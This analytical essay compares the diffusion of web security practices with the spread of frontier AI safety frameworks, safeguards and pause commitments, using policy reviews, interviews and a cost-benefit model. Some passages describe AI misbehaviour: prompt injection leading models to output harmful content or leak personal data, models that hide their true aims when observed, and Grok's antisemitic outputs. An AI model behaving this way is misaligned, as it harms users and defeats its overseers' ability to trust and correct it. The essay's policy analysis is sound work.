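# Where the spread of technology security fails as an analogy for frontier AI safety

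## What spread in technology security, and what the comparison says about AI

Since the mid-1990s, internet companies have adopted practices that protect their users and systems: encrypted web connections, logins that need more than a password, rewards for people who report software flaws, and regular reports on what governments ask them to hand over or take down. Typically a few firms went first and others followed over several years, often without a law requiring it. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are now adopting practices meant to keep those models from contributing to severe harm. Does the earlier history give reason to expect that AI safety practices will also spread without being required?

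Security diffusion here means the spread of a security practice from its first adopters to most of an industry. The Open Technology Institute, part of the American think tank New America, tried to explain this spread in *Getting Internet Companies to Do the Right Thing* (2017), which traces three practices from novelty to industry standard. Google moved first in all three cases, and the institute discloses that Google is one of its funders.

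### The practices that spread

HTTPS is the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages. It prevents anyone on the route between a reader and a website, such as the operator of a café's wifi, from reading or altering the data sent between them. It also lets the browser check that the site is the one it appears to be. Netscape, an early browser company, developed the underlying encryption in 1994. According to New America's *Case Study #1*, Google was the first major online service to turn on HTTPS by default for all its users, which it did for Gmail in 2010.

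Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, often a short code from a device the user carries, so that a thief with only the password cannot get in. Large firms and governments had used it internally since the security company RSA began selling code-generating key fobs in 1986. The Mail & Guardian's *AOL moves beyond passwords* (2004) reported that AOL was selling it to subscribers in September 2004, for $1.95 a month plus a one-time fee of $9.95. Two-factor login was already common in Scandinavia, Brazil and Singapore by then, according to CRN's *AOL Moves Beyond Passwords For Logons*. New America's *Case Study #2* nevertheless credits Google with bringing it to the general public in early 2011.

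A bug bounty is a standing offer to reward outsiders who find flaws in a firm's software and report them to the firm. Netscape announced one in October 1995 for the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, Netscape paid $1,000 for a security flaw it judged "severe" and gave company merchandise for lesser bugs. An earlier example dates from 1983, when the software company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to people who found bugs in its operating system.

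In the internet industry, a transparency report is a regular count of government demands that a company hand over users' data or remove content. Google published the first in April 2010, with figures for the second half of 2009. In its announcement, *greater transparency around government* (2010), Google said it hoped this would be a first step for the whole industry. More than fifty American internet and telecommunications companies had followed by the time of New America's *Case Study #3*. Transparency reports don't keep attackers out, but they belong with the other practices because they spread in much the same way.

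### What frontier developers do

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on guidance from over 100 independent experts, finds that some risks from these models have already caused documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. Developers most often plan for the danger that AI will help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. A frontier safety measure is anything a frontier developer does to lower the risk of severe harm from its models.

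*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' published policies and gives an idea of how common the main measures are on paper. The measures start with capability testing, in which the developer tries to find out, before release and often during training, whether a model can do specific dangerous things, such as guide a person with basic scientific training through making a known pathogen. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, levels at which the developer must add safeguards. Only seven commit to testing that draws out everything the model can do, and less thorough testing may miss the ability the developer was testing for.

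All twelve policies provide for safeguards on models in use, including filters that block dangerous requests or answers and limits on who may use a model. Eleven cover the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

Developers also publish risk assessments, which explain what they tested for, what they found and why they think a release is acceptable. Many now have a safety framework, a public policy that links dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The number of companies with such a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

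The most drastic measure is to delay a model or stop work on it, and a promise to do so under certain conditions is called a pause commitment. Nine of the policies in METR's comparison contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. These counts don't show whether a developer would keep such a promise when it became expensive.

California's SB 53 now makes some of this mandatory. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" with each new frontier model, including details such as its release date and intended uses. (These are different from the transparency reports on government demands.) Large frontier developers must also publish a framework; a California Assembly analysis of the bill puts the revenue threshold for "large" at $500 million. The framework must cover, among other things,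 the security of unreleased model weights and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The passage of the statute that METR reproduces requires developers to describe the thresholds they use and comply with their own frameworks, but it does not set the thresholds, so developers still largely choose how strict their measures are.

### Security and safety

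HTTPS and two-factor login are security practices, while most of what frontier developers promise is called safety. The terms overlap and people often use them interchangeably, but this comparison needs to distinguish them. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) defines safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) defines them in roughly the same way but counts insiders among the threats to security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead distinguishes them by intent, with safety dealing with unintentional failures and security with deliberate attacks.

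Classifying by intent and classifying by direction of harm give the same result in many cases. A model that gives dangerous medical advice by mistake is a safety problem under both tests, and a burglar in the company's servers is a security problem. The results differ for misuse. Someone who talks a model into explaining how to make a pathogen is acting deliberately, which makes this a security matter under the test of intent, but the people in danger are outside the system, which makes it a safety matter under the test of direction of harm. Direction of harm is the more useful test for the comparison with web security, because much of the disagreement is about who suffers when a measure is missing.

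Even on that test, some problems fall on both sides. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. This attacks the system, but Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that it can lead the model to produce harmful content or expose personal information. Theft of model weights is similar, because the defences are those of ordinary computer security but the worry is largely about what the thief might do to other people with the model.

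At the other extreme, some dangers involve no attacker. Some developers test for models that appear to share their developers' aims when observed but secretly pursue different ones. The history of HTTPS has no close equivalent. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also describe a security vulnerability as something present in the software before anyone finds it, whereas a safety hazard may emerge at release or years later, as the model's use and society's expectations change. Bug bounties suit security vulnerabilities much better than safety hazards.

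### The comparison as an argument

Written out in full, the case for expecting AI safety practices to spread looks something like this:

1. Over some thirty years, practices such as HTTPS, two-factor login, bug bounties and transparency reports spread from a few firms to much of the internet industry.
2. Most of this happened without a law that required it.
3. The spread came from pressures on firms, such as public crises, the example of a leading company, competition for users' trust and the arrival of easy tools.
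4. Frontier developers face similar pressures, and frontier safety measures resemble the security practices in the features that allowed those pressures to work.
5. Therefore, frontier safety measures will probably spread to most frontier developers without a law that requires them.

This is an argument from analogy, so AI only has to resemble web security in whatever made the security practices spread. The argument therefore depends heavily on getting premise 3 right.

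One weakness in the evidence for premise 3 is that New America looked for common factors among practices that had already become standard. This is a reasonable way to find candidate causes but a poor way to test them, because the same factors may also have been present where a practice failed. Some practices did fail, or at least stalled. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of DNSSEC, a set of protocols that lets computers verify the directory matching website names to numerical addresses. DNSSEC dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. Premise 1 is therefore true of the practices it names but would be false of security practices in general.

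Premise 2 is also open to dispute, since payment-card rules, browser warnings and a US government mandate all helped HTTPS spread. The history looks different depending on whether "without compulsion" means without a law or without anyone able to require it.

Premise 4 has attracted the most direct criticism. Its defenders and critics tend to argue over the same four features, which are supposed to have made the security practices spread and which, critics say, frontier safety measures lack.

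| Feature | Claim about security practices | Contrary claim about frontier safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap, and easy to add without changing the main product | Expensive in money, speed, capability or customers |
| Visibility | Outsiders can see whether a firm has adopted them | Much of the work happens inside the developer |
| User demand | Users want their accounts and card numbers protected | Users rarely ask for them, and may dislike refusals and delays |
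| Who benefits | The firm that adopts them, and its customers | Mostly people with no connection to the developer |

Sidhpurwala and colleagues regard HTTPS as a relatively successful case of self-governance, and they observe that successful security initiatives tend to involve practices a firm can add more or less separately from its main features. They suggest this may be difficult with AI models, because making a model safer can mean limiting what it can do. The capability a developer gives up this way is usually called the safety tax.

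The table leaves out exceptions on both sides. New America found that many consumers were not using two-factor login even where companies offered it, because it is less convenient than a password alone. Bucknall and colleagues note that websites suffered little direct harm from leaving their connections unencrypted, so HTTPS, the standard example of a successful practice, did little to protect many of the sites that had to install it. On the AI side, a developer that guards its model weights is protecting its own most valuable property.

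### Externalities and network effects

Two concepts from economics help explain why these features might matter. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A household that heats with damp wood saves money on fuel, but its neighbours breathe the smoke. Since the household does not pay for the smoke, it has little reason to buy drier wood, however much the neighbours would gain. Similarly, a frontier AI model might help someone carry out an attack whose victims were neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. The developer would then have less reason to prevent the attack than the size of the harm would justify, although lawsuits and damage to its reputation could make it bear some of the cost.

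A network effect exists when a product becomes more useful to each person as more people adopt it. A messaging app is useless with only one user, but once all your friends use it, it is hard to leave, even for a better app. Internet protocols also have network effects, as Bucknall and colleagues explain, and these can hinder security. If a secure protocol does a firm little good until others have adopted it, firms face a collective action problem. Each may wait for the rest, so that all of them stay with the insecure version even though they would all be better off if everyone switched.

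It is less clear whether frontier safety measures have these network effects. A filter on one developer's model catches the same requests whether or not a rival has one, though a user it refuses may be able to go to the rival instead. Externalities and competition may therefore be a better guide to whether developers will adopt such measures than the technical history of protocols.

There are three main views of the comparison. The most hopeful is that AI safety practices can spread as security practices did, through a race to the top in which one developer's good safety record pressures its rivals to match it. Opponents argue that the two fields differ too much for this, because firms adopt measures that are profitable for them, and the most expensive frontier safety measures mostly are not. The third view, which draws on the history that Bucknall and colleagues tell, is that security practices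 themselves spread widely only when something pushed them, and that AI safety practices will need a push too. In security, the push came from things such as a mandate, a free tool or a gatekeeper (a firm or body that can make a practice a condition of access).

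## The case that AI safety practices can spread as security practices did

The fullest defence of the hopeful view is a long podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), helped develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and now works at Anthropic, mostly on its Responsible Scaling Policy. His wife is Anthropic's president and one of its founders, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake at tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky agreed that this conflict of interest was a legitimate worry and said people should examine his arguments instead of trusting him.

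### Karnofsky's three routes

Karnofsky thinks a safety-minded company can reduce risk in three ways that are available only, or mainly, to companies competing at the frontier.

The first is to invent safety measures and then "make them cheap, make them practical", so that other companies are more likely to adopt them. Much of the work in developing a new safeguard is finding out how it fails. Karnofsky describes trying an idea inside a company, discovering a hundred ways in which it breaks, and fixing them until something affordable is left. The first developer does this work, and later ones can start from a design that works. He compares this to solar power, which needed subsidised research before it could compete with coal on its own merits. His main AI example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make a model much harder to jailbreak (trick into answering requests it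 should refuse).

Karnofsky also mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers and has spread throughout the industry. But he acknowledges that some people see it as a commercial improvement and doubt that it has much to do with safety. If they are right, its spread shows only that developers copy what makes their products better.

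The second route is the race to the top, in which Karnofsky expects companies to compete largely for recruits. He believes many of Anthropic's best people joined because they wanted to take on the extra burden of safety. Their talent gives the company some slack to do so. Rivals that join the race may also think of measures that the first company missed.

Wiblin raised the case of xAI with Karnofsky. Its Grok model had identified itself as Hitler and made antisemitic remarks, and the press had covered this, yet xAI was apparently still hiring. Karnofsky replied that even xAI takes some precautions and has a safety framework, and that he expects some companies to remain worse than others. This seems fair, but it means that the pressure is weakest on companies whose recruits care least about safety.

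The third route is to inform the world. A frontier developer can publish what it learns from seeing how people use powerful models and how those models behave in tests. This helps even if no rival copies its practices, so it is not really a theory of how practices spread, although the evidence might persuade others to act.

Anthropic (2026) reviewed the earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy when it announced the third, and found this route harder than it had hoped. It had expected that when a model crossed a danger threshold, this would help build agreement about the risks. In biology, however, its models came to pass most of the quick tests. Anthropic could then no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to establish that it was high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were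 available by the time such studies finished.

Karnofsky stresses cheap safety measures because he thinks many AI companies do not want to slow down and do not believe in the risks. Such companies will not adopt an expensive measure out of shared concern, so someone has to make the measure cheap or make its absence embarrassing. He rejects the common view that AI companies are racing reluctantly and would all slow down if the others did.

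### The parallel with cage-free eggs

Karnofsky's own precedent is the campaign for cage-free eggs. When Open Philanthropy became interested in farm animals, he recalls, many campaigners were staging protests with fake blood or handing out leaflets to persuade individuals to become vegan, and they probably hoped for an eventual ban on factory farming. Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard, who, like some other advocates, wanted to pressure companies directly. Advocates it funded then asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly, especially once others had.

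Karnofsky's explanation is partly that fewer parties have to agree. A new law has many interested parties, who fight over every line, whereas a company facing bad publicity can decide on its own to end it. He suggests that ten protesters might be enough to make it do so. He also says the approach "only works because there are measures that are cheap for the companies" and that help animals more than trivially. On this account, the campaign is not a precedent for measures that would seriously damage a company's business.

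He calls it the most successful programme Open Philanthropy has had. He says companies' adherence to their pledges has been pretty good, "like 50%, maybe more", with further protests against those that lapsed. This is a rough figure given in conversation. Taken at face value, it means that up to half the pledges had not been kept, so a count of pledges would have greatly overstated what had changed for the hens.

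Karnofsky does not think the parallel is exact, because AI companies are bigger than food companies and probably more willing to ignore a protest. He expects more from press coverage that affects how employees feel about their employer. He also thinks AI campaigners have more work to do in deciding what to ask for, since they often lack the kind of definite standard that animal advocates could point to. But once someone has developed a cheap and useful measure, he thinks "a little bit of whining" might be enough to get companies to adopt it.

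### Voluntary standards in earlier technologies

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, draw much more directly on the history of digital technology. They argue that private bodies should write standards for AI and that companies should be free to choose among them. A standard here is an agreed specification of how a product should work or how an organisation should manage part of its business. Mueller and Yoo call their proposal "second-best" and claim only that it would work better than regulation does in practice.

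Their most instructive example is a contest between two designs for computer networks in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The International Organization for Standardization planned one carefully in advance, with the backing of many governments, but it turned out far too complicated to be practical. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers, preferred to see working versions of a standard before approving it. Its protocols won, and the internet runs on them. The American government also failed with the Clipper chip, a scheme to give law enforcement access to encrypted communications. The chip found few users, a researcher exposed serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

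Mueller and Yoo conclude that letting several standards compete is usually better than having a regulator pick one early. They add that most of the relevant experts work in industry, and that private standards cross borders more easily than laws do. Laws can also lag behind the technology. EU lawmakers spent over a year drafting the AI Act assuming that each system would have a particular use, then had to overhaul the draft when ChatGPT appeared. For AI, Mueller and Yoo would like standards for testing models, disclosing information about them and reporting their flaws.

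This history is good evidence that private bodies can write good technical standards, but weaker evidence that companies will adopt standards that mainly protect other people. Most of the successes were standards that let products work together, such as Wi-Fi. If a laptop maker rejected Wi-Fi, its laptops couldn't join most wireless networks, and customers would notice. Mueller and Yoo concede that AI systems depend much less on uniformity than the internet does, and that some AI standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, will cost companies money without any immediate, tangible benefit.

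They offer several reasons why companies might adopt such standards anyway. Regulators may step in if voluntary efforts look inadequate. Courts may treat compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care. A company that visibly chose a weak standard over a strong one would also risk a public backlash. The first two reasons depend on the state, so "voluntary" in their proposal means that no law requires the standard, though companies that ignore it could still face legal trouble.

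### How far safety frameworks have spread

The best evidence from within AI that safety practices can spread is companies' adoption of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It hoped to start a race to the top in which companies had incentives "to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards", and to see similar policies become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. In its 2026 review, Anthropic judged that this part of the plan had worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

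In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish their own safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. Meta published its framework in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. The count was still twelve in December, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, gave the same total in March 2026. The rapid growth in 2025 therefore all came in the first few months of the year.

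METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* keeps track of who has kept the Seoul promise. As of December 2025, the twenty companies stood as follows.

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
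| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the twenty companies wrote a policy within nineteen months. That is fast by the standards of web security, where encryption took sixteen years to become Gmail's default, but writing a policy is much quicker than re-engineering a large online service. The twenty also do not include every developer. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, is missing.

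It is hard to say how much of this spread came from a race to the top. Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so there was certainly imitation. But METR and Karnofsky had been pitching the idea to AI companies since 2023, and many of the later adopters had made a public promise at an international summit. Both of these influences differ from the fear of losing recruits to a more responsible rival, and the order of events fits all three explanations.

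Imitation can also weaken safety practices. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's 2026 revision, which dropped its pause commitment, as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They are more pleased with a new clause in the same document. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective than its own and can match them at comparable cost. This clause nearly makes the race to the top company policy, and it includes Karnofsky's condition that the measure be affordable.

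### Model reports and bug bounties

Many developers publish a report with a new model, often called a model card or system card. These reports are harder to count than frameworks because they have no agreed form. Mueller and Yoo regard them as a promising start and cite the one OpenAI published for GPT-4o in August 2024. But they find that the reports vary widely in scope and often leave out details an outsider would need to evaluate the model.

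Anthropic now also promises a more demanding document, a "Risk Report", every three to six months. It covers the overall level of risk and the reasons for going ahead with a model, and it includes some models that the company uses only internally. Basic model reports have spread, but according to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer explained its decisions in this structured way as of March 2026. California requires a report with each new frontier model, so it will be hard to tell whether further adoption is voluntary.

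Bug bounties are the practice that AI companies have borrowed most directly from software security. There is little evidence that they have spread widely. Anthropic mentions hundreds of participants in its programme, but it is only one company, and Mueller and Yoo treat a common procedure for reporting flaws in AI models as something that still has to be developed. Anthropic also wants to find a way of attacking its own systems, probably with a lot of automation, that would outdo everything those participants have contributed. If it succeeds, bounties could become less important before they become standard in AI.

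### Documents and safeguards

Companies can adopt a framework document without adopting the safeguards it describes. The hopeful view is right only if adopting the framework leads companies to adopt the safeguards.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety policy led the company to do work it might not have done otherwise. Karnofsky says in the interview that when the company adopted the policy, the security team reported that it could not comply without more staff, and it got them. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the filters against chemical and biological weapons in more detail. Anthropic had to build them into its production systems, keep them fast and cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get partners who host its models to run them too. This involved many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company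 would not have managed it without something very much like the policy, though he is unsure that the result was worth all the effort. He is more ambivalent about the policy's effect on computer security, where he worries that attention to a few prominent measures displaced many small improvements.

Evidence from other companies is patchier. Anthropic says that some have introduced similar filters for biological weapons, which would mean the safeguard itself has spread, but it doesn't name or count the companies. Google DeepMind's framework seems to have had some practical effect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in *Risk Treatment* (2025) that one Google DeepMind model reached an early-warning threshold on cyberattack tests, and that the company then tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. Meta's framework, by contrast, lists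 examples of possible safeguards without committing the company to a fixed set.

The institute also tried to establish whether companies had implemented their frameworks. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), it listed Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers, and OpenAI's as in progress. It could not determine how far Google DeepMind and Meta had progressed. xAI's answer is hard to reconcile with the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which found that xAI's framework set numerical thresholds but did not specify how crossing one would lead to safeguards.

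Even as documents, most frameworks leave out much of what the best of them contain. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them and found that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Karnofsky could take some encouragement from this, because it suggests companies could improve a great deal by copying what a competitor has already found feasible. But they had been free to copy those practices all along. The idea of having a framework spread easily, while the stronger commitments in the best frameworks spread much less.

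More recent grades are also mixed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first overall, but OpenAI had taken the lead in risk assessment with a broader set of tests and more varied outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. One would hope to see such changes in a race to the top. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade despite having a framework, and Mistral, which made the Seoul promise, came last.

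### What the holders leave to government

None of the main defenders of this view thinks voluntary adoption will be enough. Karnofsky says "there's no way to get to an actual low-level risk from AI" unless government policy plays an important role. The science of making these systems safe is immature, and he thinks high assurance would require an end to the race and the same rules for everyone. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that neither Anthropic's old policy nor its new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis. He sees little prospect of sufficient regulation for now, but argues that working on companies can still make the situation better, perhaps much better.

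Anthropic could implement its current safeguards alone, but it says that stricter ones might be impossible without collective action. Its example is protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers. The research organisation RAND considers this "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

Karnofsky also saw voluntary practices partly as preparation for law. He and METR wanted companies to try out safety measures so that regulators would know which ones worked and would find it politically easier to require them. He hoped lawmakers would treat those practices as a minimum where political will was strong, and thought they might be the best anyone could get where it was weak.

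## The case that the differences are decisive

Sceptics disagree with Karnofsky mainly about how far voluntary adoption of safety measures will go. They expect it to stop roughly where the measures no longer pay for themselves, and they doubt that measures against the most severe harms will pay for themselves.

Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, had left OpenAI and had called the global race towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most kinds of work) a "very risky gamble". Three months later, Adler warned in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, against relying on a race to the top.

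Adler accepts that competition improves some kinds of safety. When a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, customers complain and the company hurries to fix it, and then its rivals need a fix too. But this pressure does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. That would require getting every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough, which Adler calls the adoption problem. He proposes to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices.

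This is a much higher bar than New America's for HTTPS, which counts as a success because most of the industry adopted it. Adler's evidence that AI developers are falling short of his bar is fairly thin. He points out that Meta published a framework 17 months after Anthropic, which shows that the practice spread slowly but not why.

### Adding safety to a finished product

The safety tax may be part of the reason. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat contrast it with security practices that did not change the product itself. Their examples are HTTPS and software signing, which lets users check who published a program and that nobody has altered it since. Easy tools helped both catch on, and signing spread rapidly after the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, in which attackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used software.

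An online shop can encrypt its connections and still sell the same goods. But a model that refuses questions about dangerous pathogens may also refuse to help a vaccine researcher, and customers cannot use a delayed model until its release. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suspect that an industry focused on rapid progress will be unwilling to accept these losses for the sake of safety.

This argument applies to some measures better than others. Guarding model weights takes little or nothing away from customers, and a filter can run alongside a model much as encryption runs alongside a website. Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede that adoption may widen as AI safety tools mature.

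Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, meaning getting a model to behave as intended. This is plausible for the kinds of alignment that customers notice, since a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. It is less obviously true of dangers that no customer has yet encountered. Some safety measures help the product and others hurt it, so it makes sense to consider them one at a time.

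### The adoption condition

A simple inequality allows a comparison between very different measures. If a firm cares only about money, it will adopt a measure when

s·H·Δp + v·D − C − K > 0

The terms are:

- H, the total harm, in money, if the bad event happens;
- Δp, the amount by which the measure cuts the probability of that event;
- s, the share of the harm that falls on the firm itself;
- D, the reward the firm would get from customers, recruits or others who want the measure;
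- v, the chance that those people can tell the measure is there;
- C, the direct cost of the measure, including any loss of quality in the product;
- K, the business the firm loses to rivals because of it.

This is the adoption condition. Its first term is the expected loss the firm avoids, and its second is the expected reward for being seen to take care.

For society, a measure is worth having, roughly, if H·Δp is greater than C. The term s disappears because it doesn't matter to society which firm suffers the harm, and K largely disappears because the business one firm loses goes to another. A measure can therefore pass society's test by a wide margin and still fail the firm's.

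### Three worked cases

The numbers in the following cases are invented. In each case, the firm gets no reward for the measure and loses no business to rivals, so v·D and K are both zero, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

A small website is considering a security measure that costs $100. A break-in would cost the site $20,000, and the measure lowers the chance of one by 1 percentage point. The measure therefore saves the site an expected 1% × $20,000 = $200, which is $100 more than it costs. The site should adopt it even if its owner doesn't care about anyone else's welfare.

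A network operator could filter out forged traffic, which is data sent with a false return address. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the internet's basic protocols could not check the stated source of data, so an attacker could pose as a trusted computer. Filtering would cost the operator $10,000 and save other people $50,000 in expected damage. But it would not make the operator's own network any safer, so s is zero and the operator loses $10,000.

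A frontier developer worth $1 trillion is considering whether to delay a model for more safety work. The delay would cost it $3 billion and reduce the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would do $20 trillion of harm, including the destruction of the company. The developer's expected benefit from the delay is 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion, while the world's is 0.1% × $20 trillion = $20 billion. On these figures the developer releases the model now.

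| | Website | Network operator | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented, H·Δp | $200 | $50,000 | $20 billion |
| Firm's share of the harm, s | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Gain to the firm, s·H·Δp | $200 | $0 | $1 billion |
| Cost, C | $100 | $10,000 | $3 billion |
| Net result for the firm | +$100 | −$10,000 | −$2 billion |
| Net result for everyone | +$100 | +$40,000 | +$17 billion |

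The network operator's measure is ordinary technology security, and it fails for much the same reason as the developer's delay. So the adoption condition distinguishes measures that mostly protect the firm paying for them from measures that mostly protect other people. Because both kinds exist in security and in AI safety, the condition does not separate the two fields.

The developer's result also depends heavily on the numbers. The delay would pay for the developer if it cut the risk by more than 0.3 percentage points, but it would be worthwhile for the world at anything above 0.015 points. A profit-seeking developer would therefore refuse delays across the wide range between those figures, even though they would be worth making. If someone found a way to get the same safety for less than $1 billion, the developer would adopt it unprompted. Karnofsky hopes to achieve this by making safety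 measures cheap.

### What each difference changes

Harm to outsiders enters through s. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a real person, for example, that person suffers psychological and social harm that the developer does not. It is unclear how well existing liability law would correct this. Responsibility may be divided among the developer, the company that built the application and the user, and outsiders often lack the information to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

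For everyday errors, s may matter less, because customers are among the victims. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's does not. The provider still has a reason to improve the model, because agencies will pay more for a safer one.

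In this model, the part of an agency's costs that further safety training can remove is proportional to b/n^β. Here n is the effective amount of safety training data, b is how expensive the errors are, and β is how quickly more data reduces them. Each batch of data helps less than the last, so an agency stops buying when the next batch would cost more than it saves. Gordon and Loeb proposed the same formula for the risk of security breaches in 2002, so the comparison with security is very close for this kind of error.

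In Tsoy's model, competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider, however, may spend too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value its safety work creates. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy also expressly excludes catastrophic risks, so the encouraging finding about the agencies' spending does not apply to the developer in the worked case.

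Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Markets help discourage accidents that hurt customers, because customers can take their money elsewhere, while third parties depend much more on liability. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, so he has an interest in finding that the market falls short. But this distinction is standard in the economics of accidents.

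Bankruptcy also limits s, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Trout asked whether frontier developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. He thought Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft certainly could and many start-ups might not. To his surprise, he concluded that insolvency was not what mainly distorted developers' incentives. The leading start-ups have become much larger since, which strengthens his conclusion for harms of that size. The conclusion does not extend to the worked case, where the harm is twenty times what the developer is worth.

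The law could raise s. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes requiring developers to put up money before they deploy a very powerful system, and to forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not a disaster follows. Developers would then pay while they were still solvent. But relying on such a law would mean giving up the premise that safety practices will spread without one.

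D depends on user demand. Trout's example is hallucination, in which a model presents made-up claims as fact. Hallucinations put businesses off using AI for important work, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. He doubts that work on rare catastrophes brings a similar reward. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the survey's examples of safety research also included work on biased AI, fewer respondents wanted it prioritized "much more", which he takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey evidence is suggestive at best, because it measures opinions about priorities, not developers' spending.

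Strong demand brings little reward if nobody can see the measure, so v multiplies D. In the developer's case, a $5 billion reward would cover the $2 billion shortfall only if v were at least 40%. Encryption has a high v because a browser can check for it. Most people cannot tell how thoroughly a developer tested a model, and Trout notes that even business customers struggle to evaluate such complex and fast-changing systems.

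The Red Hat argument concerns C. For a website, C is the price of adding a tool, but for a developer it may include answers the model no longer gives and months without revenue from the model. Competition adds K. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Trout thinks this risk matters especially to start-ups, which may see falling behind as a more immediate threat to their survival than a rare accident. Since K was zero in the worked case, a real delay could be harder to justify commercially than the table suggests.

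### What the condition leaves out

The adoption condition assumes that a firm acts only to make money, but the leaders of frontier developers also have strong views about what they are building. Trout imagines requiring Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, to keep $20 billion in cash at their companies in case of a major accident. He doubts they would behave much differently, and concludes that a calculation based on current assets leaves out future profits and motives other than money.

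Those motives could help, as Anthropic's commitment to its own safety policy seems to have helped with its filters against biological weapons. But a leader who thinks the winner of the race will decide humanity's future may also see speed as a moral duty, particularly if they distrust the rival likely to win otherwise.

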